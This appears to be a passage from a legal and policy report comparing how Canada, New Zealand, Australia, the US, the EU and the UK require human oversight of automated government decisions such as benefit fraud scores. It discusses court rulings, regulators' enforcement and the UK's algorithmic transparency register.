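The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the latest amendments, kept the distinction between Levels II and III but described the human role in more detail. At Levels I and II, software could still decide alone, but people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override its decisions. At Level III and above, people would review the system's recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override them.

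The draft also required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and to use these records to correct problems. Comparing overrides with complaints would help a department interpret a low override rate. If officials overrode 2% of suspensions but most people who complained about a suspension won, the department should suspect that its officials were missing errors.

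Other proposals included notice and staff training at every level, approval by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II, and accuracy tests before launch. Departments would also have to make sure that ways of challenging a decision were timely, effective and easy to use.

According to the Government of Canada, the final amendments increased transparency, made senior officials more accountable, and improved testing and monitoring. In May 2026 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still listed human involvement among the requirements that increase with the impact level. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the questionnaire keeps changing and that the team responsible for it calls it a work in progress.

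### Exclusions and the consequences of breach

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to some large ones. The most important of these is probably the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefits. The law that created the agency keeps it outside the directive. The directive also excludes the Canadian Armed Forces, although it covers the Department of National Defence.

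The 2023 version excluded seven officers who report to Parliament, including the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. The 2024 draft removed this list and encouraged organisations that the directive does not cover to follow it voluntarily.

The directive exempts systems from before April 2020 until a department significantly modifies them. It also exempts research and tests, but it covers a pilot as soon as the pilot affects real people. It formally excludes national security systems, although the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to comply with as much of the directive as they safely can. A department can also ask a central review board for an exception.

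The directive does not bind provinces or cities. Provinces run most social assistance in Canada, so many of the people who depend most on benefits deal with authorities that the directive does not cover.

If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board may take any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. Its compliance framework sets out separate consequences for institutions and individual officials. These penalties are internal, and the directive gives a claimant no compensation. She can complain to the department or ask a court to review the decision under ordinary administrative law. In court, a breach of the directive might help her argue that the process was unfair.

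The directive is separate from Canada's federal Privacy Act, which has no equivalent of Article 22. The directive does require departments to check that their data complies with the Act, and the assessment asks whether they have completed a privacy impact assessment. But only the directive requires departments to involve a person, so a department could breach that requirement without breaching the Act.

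A Quebec statute on public bodies' use of personal information requires those bodies to tell people about decisions based exclusively on automated processing, explain the main reasons on request, and let the person affected put their case to an employee who can review the decision. Claimants in Quebec therefore have a legal right that they would not have against a federal department. But the right applies only when software decides alone, whereas the federal directive also covers decisions in which software assists a person.

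### New Zealand's voluntary charter

New Zealand launched its Algorithm Charter in July 2020. Signing is voluntary for agencies, and the signatories include the Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits. The charter does not define "algorithm", so signatories cannot avoid it by arguing that a tool is too simple to count as one.

Signatories use a risk matrix to decide whether to apply the charter. The agency rates how likely an unintended harmful outcome is (improbable, occasional or probable) and how serious it would be (low, moderate or high). Signatories could apply the charter if the combined risk is low, should apply it if moderate and must apply it if high. The council's fraud score would almost certainly be high-risk. Harm is probable because most flags are wrong, and losing housing benefit is serious.

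The charter's commitment on human oversight has three parts:

- naming a contact for public inquiries about algorithms;
- providing a way to challenge or appeal decisions that algorithms inform;
- clearly explaining the role of humans in those decisions.

None of these requires a person to look at a case before the decision takes effect. An agency that suspended all 400 payments automatically could keep the commitment by explaining that no human was involved and publishing an appeals address. The commitment is much weaker than Canada's rule for Level III, even though the charter calls it human oversight.

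Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, later gave agencies a more detailed way to assess their algorithms. Tweedie's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* sets out the process and accompanying questionnaires, which she developed with advice from the Government Chief Privacy Officer and the Ministry of Social Development, among others. Unlike the Canadian tool, the guide is not part of a directive that requires a human to make the final decision at a given level.

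A signatory that breaks the charter faces criticism but no fine. New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 is enforceable, but it contains no general right to avoid a solely automated decision. It does require agencies to take reasonable steps to check that personal information is accurate before using it. When agencies compare their records to find discrepancies, which the Act calls information matching, they must also generally notify a person before acting against them. A claimant whose benefit record conflicted with another agency's data might therefore get a chance to respond before her payments stopped, whether or not the agency had signed the charter.

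### Australia's guidance and planned legislation

Australian guidance starts from administrative law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, tells agencies to check whether legislation allows a computer to make the decision, and warns them about automating discretion. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 is one law that allows computer programs to make decisions, and the head of the department remains legally responsible for them.

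The NSW Ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems* tells state agencies to assume that they can never fully automate a discretionary decision. It adds that the person deciding may need access to the information the system used and enough time to consider its output and the individual's circumstances. An official who has 63 seconds per claim and sees only a score lacks both the time and the information. The advice is more specific about time than the ICO's five criteria, but it is still guidance.

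Since December 2025, a revised Australian federal policy on AI in government has required agencies to assess the impact of certain AI systems. It binds officials in much the same way as the Canadian directive, but it applies to AI rather than to automated decisions in general. It may therefore not cover simple formulas like the one behind Robodebt, the unlawful scheme that raised debts against benefit recipients.

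In 2023 Australia's royal commission on Robodebt recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government. It said people should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain on their websites when they use automation, and experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on such a framework from November 2024 to January 2025, and asked which safeguards should apply before, during and after a decision. A statute would give Australians rights that no directive or charter provides, but its value will depend on whether it requires human involvement or only disclosure.

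From 10 December 2026, amendments to Australia's Privacy Act 1988 require organisations, including federal agencies, to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty covers decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests. It applies whether a program decides alone or does work substantially and directly related to a human decision, so adding an official would not exempt the fraud score. But a claimant would have to find the information in a general policy, and the amendments would not give her a right to have a person reconsider her case.

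### The United States and high-impact AI

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its March 2024 memorandum M-24-10, issued under the Biden administration, distinguished between AI that affects safety and AI that affects rights. For AI that affects rights, agencies generally had to notify people of adverse decisions and, where practicable, let them opt out in favour of a human alternative.

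The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, which has a single category, high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. If a federal agency used the council's fraud score, adding an approval button would not remove the score from this category.

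Agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for high-impact AI. They must test systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train the people who operate them. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system.

Like New Zealand's charter, M-25-21 does not generally require a person to make the final decision. Agencies could probably suspend benefits automatically if they monitored the software and offered prompt review. The memorandum also dropped the earlier general duties to notify people and let them opt out, which weakens the right to review.

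An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, for example if following it would seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing and report it to OMB. The memorandum exempts national security systems and does not directly bind the states, which administer much of the American welfare system.

Later orders in 2025 left these minimum practices in place. A July 2025 order required agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and in December OMB issued instructions for applying it. Another order that month targeted state AI laws. Neither order concerned how closely an official must examine an individual case.

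The strongest American protection for benefit claimants dates from 1988, when Congress amended the Privacy Act of 1974 to regulate computer matching, such as comparing benefit claims with a state's wage records. An agency generally may not suspend or reduce a federal benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information and given the person notice and time to contest it. If no other rule sets a period, the person has 30 days.

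This could be better than an approval button for the claimant with irregular shifts. The agency would have to verify her income, and she could send in her payslips while she was still receiving payments. But the law covers only matches between sets of records, so a fraud score based on a single database would probably fall outside it.

### International principles and the main design choices

International bodies have also issued non-binding principles on oversight. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its *Good Practice Principles for Data Ethics in the Public Sector* in 2021. The fourth of its ten principles recommends that governments keep control of the data that goes into their systems and take a risk-based approach to automating decisions. Canada's impact levels are a detailed version of that approach.

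In September 2025 the Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI. The Assembly's members include the privacy commissioners of Canada, New Zealand and Australia. They can use the resolution to press their governments for better oversight, but it gives them no new enforcement powers.

The table compares the national rules.

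| Instrument | When a person must take part | Force | Link to data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Before the decision at Levels III and IV | Binds most federal departments | Separate, but requires compliance with the Privacy Act |
| New Zealand's charter | No fixed point; people must be able to challenge decisions | Voluntary | Separate from the Privacy Act |
| Australian guidance | Whenever the decision requires discretion | Advisory | Separate; the Privacy Act adds a disclosure duty from December 2026 |
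| US memorandum M-25-21 | Suitable oversight, plus human review on appeal where appropriate | Binds federal agencies, with waivers | Separate; the Privacy Act adds checks on computer matching |

Grading oversight by risk lets a government focus its officials' time where mistakes do most harm, rather than on decisions that a department can easily correct. The weakness is that a department can influence which risk level its decisions fall into. In the Canadian example, 11 points on a questionnaire that the department fills in itself determine whether anyone looks at a claim before payment stops. Britain's rule covers all significant decisions, so it is harder to manipulate in this way, but it also slows down decisions in the claimant's favour.

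The Canadian approach would be better if some outcomes required human involvement regardless of the total score. For example, it could require a department to involve a person before stopping a payment that someone needs for rent, even if the department's data protection and documentation are excellent.

A binding rule matters only if someone checks whether officials follow it, and audits and registers are needed to establish how far departments comply. But a binding directive gives an auditor a definite requirement to check. In Canada, an auditor can ask a department who made the final decision at Level III. New Zealand's charter allows an agency to use no human at all, so an auditor there could ask only whether the agency had kept the promise it made under the charter.

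Because these rules are separate from privacy law, they can cover decisions that officials make with software's help, which Article 22 misses. Canada's directive even protects businesses, which data protection law generally does not. However, a claimant usually has no regulator to enforce the rules for her and no right to compensation when an agency breaks them. A privacy statute could do more, as the American law on computer matching suggests. It requires agencies to verify information and give notice before stopping a benefit, whether software or an official makes the final decision.

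## Court judgments and regulators' decisions

Unlike Canada's directive and New Zealand's charter, European data protection law lets people both complain to a regulator and sue, so disputes over the words "solely" and "meaningful" reach the courts. Most of these disputes concern lenders and taxi apps, but Austrian judges have applied the same reasoning to a public employment service.

### When the score is the decision

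The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had sent the lender negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she challenged the rejection in court in Wiesbaden.

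The Wiesbaden judges saw a gap in the law if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether the score itself could be the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender draws strongly on the score. The court found that all three of the article's conditions were met. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a probability. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. It also affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

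This places the decision before the refusal. The judges examined how far the bank's action depended on the score, not what bank staff did before turning someone down. An employee who merely signs the refusal therefore acts too late to count as human involvement.

The result depends on a factual finding, according to a 2023 comment on Verfassungsblog, a German law blog. If the evidence had shown that banks lend to half of the people with low scores, the same test could have led to the opposite result.

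In the same judgment, the CJEU also held that a law authorising automated decisions must give people at least the right to human intervention, to express their view and to challenge the decision. Article 22(3) omits decisions authorised by legislation, and the court relied on the GDPR's preamble without explaining the omission. A law that authorised automatic suspension of benefits and offered only an explanation and a tribunal appeal would now probably not meet the court's requirements.

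### A fraud score passed to a caseworker

Suppose a ministry in an EU country calculates fraud scores and sends them to councils, where officials decide whether to suspend housing benefit. The ministry is in SCHUFA's position and the council is in the bank's. If an official suspends payment on 392 of 400 flagged claims, the score would probably count as the decision, because a high score almost always leads to suspension, and the ministry would need a law that authorises it. If the official spends 15 minutes on each file and releases payment on 250 of the claims, the score mainly determines whose file the official opens.

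The test is harder to apply to an accurate system, because even a careful official would rarely override it. The CJEU did not say how to tell such an official from one who never opens a file. It would make sense to check how much the official relies on the scores rather than how often they agree with them, for example by giving the official a sample of files without the scores and comparing the results. This difficulty hardly arises in the council example, because most of the flags are wrong.

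A council that calculates its own scores could argue that SCHUFA doesn't apply to it. The CJEU reasoned partly that the person affected could not get an explanation from anyone, and a council that built the software can provide one. But the court also wanted to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 by treating a score as mere preparation for a decision, and a council can do that with scores it calculates itself.

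British courts do not have to follow CJEU judgments made after 2020, although they may take them into account. A claimant there would have to persuade the court that the score itself can be the "decision" in the new Article 22A.

### The Austrian jobseeker algorithm

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a model in 2016 to estimate how likely jobseekers were to find work. The model used ten kinds of data, including age group, gender, education, health impairments, care duties and the regional labour market. It sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects, which affected what help they could get. Those with low prospects had access to 90–95% of support measures but not to expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

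The AMS planned to make the model compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned this unless the AMS found a suitable legal basis by then. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but argued that nobody outside the AMS could enforce those guidelines and that some advisers might rely on the score alone. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020 because the advisers made the decision.

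In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), decided two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) overturned the lower court's ruling. It noted that in SCHUFA, too, the bank had made the final decision. It accepted that training and instructions might prevent advisers from relying exclusively on the model, but Article 22 would still apply if the model was the decisive factor in the grouping. The lower court had made no findings on what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it, so it had to hear the case again.

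This test could be stricter than the ICO's draft criteria, because an adviser with authority, training and time might still defer to the score in nearly every case.

The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025, this time after looking at how advisers would use the model. PPC Land describes the findings that supported this result:

- Advisers interviewed every jobseeker before assessing them.
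- They had training on factors the model ignored, such as motivation, debt and housing.
- They could see reasons for the classification and ask a specialist in their office to check it.
- They could correct the result, and the software could not overwrite their correction.
- The AMS tracked corrections so that it could step in if advisers routinely accepted the score.

The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The judges considered the precautions sufficient and saw no sign that advisers would treat the score as decisive. Most of these findings describe how the AMS organised the work, and an override rate from the pilot, which began in late 2018, would have shown more directly whether advisers departed from the score. But the arrangements are far more substantial than an approval button, and the tracking would at least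 have let managers discover a problem.

The ruling left other objections open. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) also identifies risks to transparency and procedural fairness, which an interview only partly addresses.

Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although the regulator could still seek an extraordinary one. The AMS won the case, but the regulator's ban had already ended the system. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had been forced to delete all the data and that the project is over.

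To rely on this ruling, a council would have to talk to claimants before stopping their payments. At 30 minutes each, 400 interviews would take one official 200 hours, or nearly 29 working days.

### Token review at Uber and Ola

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers. In April 2023 it ruled on cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola with the support of a drivers' union. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. Uber said that specialist staff in Kraków had investigated before it did so, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

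The appeal judges concluded that the human involvement in Uber's decisions was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its staff had, or that they could really influence the outcome. The drivers had also had no chance to discuss the accusations with those staff.

Uber lost partly because it had to provide evidence of who had reviewed the cases and how, which only the company knew. Its general description of the process was not enough. An authority in the same position would need training records, notes on individual cases and examples of reviewers rejecting a flag.

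The Ola ruling concerned a system even more like the council's software. The judges ordered the company to explain how it used "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles in automated decisions on allocating work. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 because it had not properly complied with the earlier ruling in its drivers' favour.

The table compares the human roles in these cases with that of the council official who approves suspensions.

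| Case | Who had the final say | Evidence about that person's role | Solely automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA, 2023 | The lender | A low score led to refusal in almost all cases | Yes, the score was itself the decision |
| Uber, 2023 | Staff in Kraków | Nothing to show their expertise or influence, and no conversation with the drivers | Yes |
| AMS, 2025 | The employment adviser | An interview, training, power to correct the score, and monitoring | No |
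| The invented council | An official with 63 seconds per claim | Sees only the score and has no contact with the claimant | Probably |

The two courts that looked at the reviewers both considered whether the reviewers had spoken to the person affected. Neither the ICO's five criteria nor the Working Party's guidelines requires such a conversation, but it is a practical way for a reviewer to learn something that isn't in the software's data.

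### Proving reliance and getting an explanation

A claimant using the SCHUFA ruling has to show that the official depended on the score, but the evidence is in the authority's files. German courts at first disagreed about who has to prove this. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth presumed that a company which pays for scores relies on them, unless someone proves otherwise. Two months later, in *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025), the appeal court OLG Nürnberg put the burden of proof on the person affected.

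According to Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on 21 October 2026 that people can demand details of how a credit score was calculated only after the score has had a noticeable effect on a contract. But it also ruled that German courts must presume a score caused a refusal if the refusal came promptly after the credit agency sent the score. The judges overturned rulings that had favoured consumers, and a court in Dresden must rehear four cases, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

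Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that people can now examine a score only after it has harmed them. The objection is reasonable as policy, since an error is easier to correct before somebody loses a flat because of it. But the court's position is easier to defend as a reading of the GDPR, which ties the duty to explain the logic to automated decisions. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court took a similar view in June 2026, confirming that the mere possibility of harm does not give someone a right to this explanation (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

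If a court applied the German presumption to benefits, it would help claimants considerably, because an automatic suspension takes effect as soon as a claimant is flagged. But claimants would still have to know that a score existed.

In February 2025, the CJEU had considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Maltese data protection authority, the IDPC, an Austrian court had found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The customer then tried to enforce that decision, and a court in Vienna asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

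A person subject to an automated decision can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, according to the CJEU ruling quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Handing over a complex formula does not achieve this. The judges suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

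For the claimant with irregular warehouse shifts, this could mean telling her in a letter that her score was 84, that payment stops above 80, and that her score would have been 62 if her monthly income had been steady. She would then know to send her payslips and shift rota as evidence. She would not learn this from a general statement that the council considers income, household and payment history.

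Organisations often refuse to explain automated decisions by claiming trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did. They can no longer decide for themselves whether that claim is justified. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that they must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides what the person may see. A council therefore could not refuse an explanation simply because its software supplier considers the model confidential.

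### Privacy, equality and administrative law

Article 22 is poorly suited to software that assists officials. *When is a decision automated*, an academic article, argues that the legal definitions do not capture these systems and proposes analysing which fundamental rights each system affects. Some of the best-known judgments on government algorithms already rest on rights other than the one in Article 22.

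SyRI was a Dutch system that combined data from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 broad categories of data, including work, debts and housing. If the system flagged someone, this led to a risk report, which officials could use to start an investigation. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so the judges could not check whether the system was accurate or discriminatory.

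The judges found that a risk report had a significant effect on people's private lives, even though it had no direct legal effect. They left open whether it was also an automated decision under the GDPR. Officials reviewed the hits before sending reports, but the judges still ruled against the system. Checking individual results can't make up for a model that nobody outside the government can examine.

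In Britain, the Court of Appeal considered a human check in *Bridges* (2020). South Wales Police used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and an officer looked at each possible match before anyone intervened. The court ruled in favour of Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had twice been near the cameras in Cardiff, on three grounds. The rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The data protection impact assessment was deficient as a result. The police had not done enough to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities.

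The police relied on the officer's check to answer the concern about discrimination, and the lower court accepted this. The appeal judges thought the check was an important safeguard but not enough, because people also make mistakes when they identify faces. The duty to consider equality applies to how an authority chooses and tests a system. If the council's software wrongly flagged one ethnic group more often than others, the official who approves suspensions one by one would be unlikely to notice the pattern.

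The Australian case of *Pintarich* (2018) shows a different danger to the person affected. A taxpayer had asked the tax office to cancel the interest on his debt. An officer entered information into a system that produced a standard letter offering to accept about A$839,000, including interest. He paid, but the tax office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

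Two of the three judges in the Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The officer had not decided to cancel the interest, so the letter was not a decision and the taxpayer could not hold the office to it. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to change with technology and that people should be able to rely on what an authority sends them.

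The majority's approach in *Pintarich* has almost the opposite effect to Article 22, which gives people additional rights when no human is involved in a decision. In *Pintarich*, the lack of human involvement meant there was nothing to enforce. An authority could exploit this by denying that its software had decided anything. Legislation can prevent this, as Australian social security law does.

### Whether a court can enforce guidance

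British public law offers an indirect way to enforce official guidance, because an authority must follow its own published policy unless it has a good reason not to. In the main example, *Lumba* (2011), the Home Office's published policy favoured releasing foreign nationals who had finished a prison sentence and were awaiting deportation, but officials secretly applied a policy of detaining almost all of them. The Supreme Court held that the detention was unlawful, but the claimants received only nominal damages because the Home Office could lawfully have detained them anyway.

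If a department publishes a policy that an official will examine every fraud flag before a payment stops, and then suspends a claimant's benefit automatically, the claimant could argue that the department broke its own policy. She would not need to show that the policy was binding when the department adopted it.

The argument is weaker for the government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, which the council in the example did not write and may never have adopted. Much of its wording is also too vague for her to prove a breach, and even a 63-second approval arguably satisfies the instruction that a person should make the final decision.

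The kind of document may also affect whether a claimant can enforce it. In 2022 the Court of Appeal rejected a challenge by the campaign group Good Law Project to ministers' use of WhatsApp and private email, which government policies restricted. It held that the public could not enforce those policies because they dealt with internal administration. A department could argue that an ethics framework for its data scientists does too. The claimant could reply that the instruction about final decisions directly concerns how the department uses its powers over people like her. The claimant's argument seems stronger, but no reported judgment appears to have applied the *Lumba* rule to a data ethics framework.

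*Administrative law and the machines of government* (2019) found no clear understanding of how English administrative law would apply to machine learning in public bodies. Even if the claimant won, the department could normally change its policy openly and then suspend payments automatically, as far as the statute allowed.

Guidance can also matter because it is missing or too loose. In *Bridges*, the judges found that the national surveillance camera code and the police force's own policies did not limit officers' discretion enough to satisfy the right to privacy. A public body that uses intrusive software therefore has a legal reason to write precise rules, which it must then follow.

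### Regulators' decisions against public bodies

Regulators have acted against public bodies that use risk scores and surveillance technology, but the important decisions rarely rest on Article 22.

| Body | Regulator's action | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Austrian employment service | Ban, 2020, which a court later annulled | No adequate legal basis, and Article 22 |
| Dutch tax authority | Fine of €2.75 million, 2021 | Unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data |
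| Dutch tax authority | Fine of €3.7 million, 2022 | A fraud blacklist without a legal basis, with inaccurate data and poor security |
| UK Home Office | Enforcement notice and warning, 2024 | Poor assessment of privacy risks, and inadequate information for migrants wearing GPS tags |

The first Dutch fine followed the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had kept data it no longer needed on the dual nationality of Dutch citizens, and had used applicants' nationality as an indicator in a model that selected risky applications. The second fine concerned a list of possible fraudsters that the authority kept for years. The list included some 270,000 people, many of them wrongly. In both cases the regulator could establish a breach without deciding how closely officials had examined each file.

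Article 22 is rare in such decisions partly because a breach of it is harder to prove. A regulator can prove that a database has no legal basis by reading the law and inspecting the database, but to prove that a human review was a formality, it needs evidence of how officials carried out the review. A finding that there is no legal basis can also end the whole practice, whereas an authority that loses on Article 22 might just add a more convincing review.

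Regulators have used the rules on automated decisions more directly against companies. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that in September 2025 the Austrian authority found the credit agency KSV1870 had broken Article 22 with scores that led an energy supplier to reject customers automatically. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes a substantial fine in Hamburg for failing to explain automated rejections.

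Some countries bar regulators from fining public authorities, and others cap the fines. Germany and Austria generally exempt public authorities, and France exempts the state. Ireland limits fines to €1 million for public bodies that do not compete with private companies, and Sweden sets a maximum of 10 million kronor (about €900,000). Regulators can still order these bodies to stop processing data. For a ministry, such an order may well be worse than a fine, as the end of the AMS project suggests.

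### British reprimands and the handling of complaints

The ICO can fine public bodies but has avoided doing so. In June 2022 it announced that it would rely more on reprimands, which are published criticisms without a financial penalty, and keep fines for the most serious cases. After a two-year trial it decided to continue with this approach. In July 2024, for example, it reprimanded a school in Essex that had introduced facial recognition for canteen payments without first assessing the risks.

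The ICO reduces fines for public bodies even in serious cases. In 2024 it fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for accidentally publishing details of its entire workforce, and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without this policy.

The ICO argues that fining a public body takes money from public services and can hurt the people whose data the body mishandled. That is true of a council, which would have to cut something else to pay. But a reprimand does not order the council to change anything, and if quick approvals save it money, criticism alone may not persuade it to spend more time on each file. An enforcement notice requiring proper reviews would suit this problem better than a fine or a reprimand.

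Individual claimants also depend on the ICO taking up their complaints. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that in June 2026 critics threatened the ICO with legal action and accused it of "ignoring" thousands of complaints. They compared its new system for sorting complaints to a "digital bin". The ICO had defended the change in its 2025 consultation, citing the rising number of complaints and the need to concentrate on those involving the greatest harm.

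That defence is partly convincing, because a regulator that investigates every late reply to a data request has less time to examine a benefits algorithm. But one claimant's complaint about a suspension looks minor, and the ICO might recognise the fault in the software only after comparing many such complaints. A good sorting system would have to look for patterns across complaints.

A claimant has limited options if the ICO does not resolve their complaint. In *Delo* (2023) the Court of Appeal held that the ICO has broad discretion over how far to investigate and need not reach a conclusion on every complaint. EU law is formally more demanding. The CJEU noted in *SCHUFA* that a court must be able to review a regulator's decision on a complaint in full, which allowed OQ to challenge the authority in Hesse.

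### Who goes to court

The people in these cases are unusual because many had organisations behind them. A union backed the drivers, civil society groups brought the SyRI case, and the human rights organisation Liberty supported Bridges. In the AMS dispute no jobseeker was a party, because the regulator started the case itself. Such disputes also take a long time. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the CJEU's ruling. A tenant who has lost her housing benefit needs the money within weeks, and if the council restores it after she complains, she has little reason to sue.

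The number of judgments is therefore a poor guide to how often officials approve scores without checking them. Most of the council's honest claimants never complain, and the complaints that are made might not lead to a court case. If there are no rulings against benefits offices, their reviews could be good, or claimants might not know about the software or be able to afford a lawyer. Those who sue are also likely to have clearer evidence or better support than most, so their cases are not a fair sample of how officials use scores.

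## Registers, audits and reviews of compliance

Courts review only the systems that somebody challenges. A register should cover the others too, because public bodies have to complete it whether or not anyone complains. Britain's register uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template in which a public body describes an algorithmic tool and what staff do with its output.

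The government published the first version of the standard in November 2021 and piloted it in 2022, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public sector innovation. Departments have had to use it since February 2024. The rule also covers arm's-length bodies (agencies and similar organisations that work at some distance from ministers) if they provide public services or routinely deal with the public. Both must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions with public effect or interacts directly with the public, as *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) explains. This includes tools that only assist decisions, so a central department using the council's fraud score would need to publish a record even if an official approved every suspension. The standard is still only a recommendation for councils, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency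 Recording Standard Hub*.

The government enforces the rule mainly through its control of funding. In a February 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray told MPs that a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives funds for a tool within the scope of the standard. The published guidance is less strict. It asks about this commitment only for spending requests that officials have rated high-risk or marked for closer control, and it tells teams that answering "no" will not lead to automatic rejection. Tools that were already running, or that existing staff built without a new budget, might never go through this check.

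### How complete the British register is

In March 2024 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, published a survey on AI in government. Computer Weekly reported that only eight of 32 organisations said they were "always or usually compliant" with the standard. The register held seven records, fewer than the number of organisations that considered themselves compliant, though some of the eight may have had no tools that needed a record.

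A year later, the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines public spending, complained of slow progress. Its *Use of AI in Government* (2025) asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to report within six months on how far departments were complying. The government gave departments until the end of 2025 to publish records for every relevant tool they had identified by March of that year. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that they met this deadline.

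Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* overstates the result by calling it "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. The deadline did not apply to arm's-length bodies or to tools that departments identified later, and the process relied on departments to find their own tools. Murray also told MPs that no single reporting mechanism counts every AI tool in use. Without that total, nobody can calculate what share of the tools has a record.

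The register has still grown quickly since early 2025. The last count in the table comes from Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an independent project that downloaded every record and found that 73 public bodies had published records. The count is undated, but its total suggests that it is later than the others.

| Date | Records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| After the 2022 pilots | 6 | OECD OPSI |
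| March 2024 | 7 | Computer Weekly |
| January 2025 | 33 | Public Accounts Committee |
| May 2025 | Over 70 | Government Digital Service |
| November 2025 | Over 100 | ICO |
| April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |
| Probably after April 2026 | 136 | Tesseract |

Ministers themselves have given Parliament different counts of the records. In July 2025 Feryal Clark said there were over 70 (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). In November Murray put the number at "over 36", in an answer on another page of Parallel Parliament. Murray may have given the size of one batch as the total, since a May 2025 blog post, Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), announced 26 new records from central bodies and 10 from devolved and local ones.

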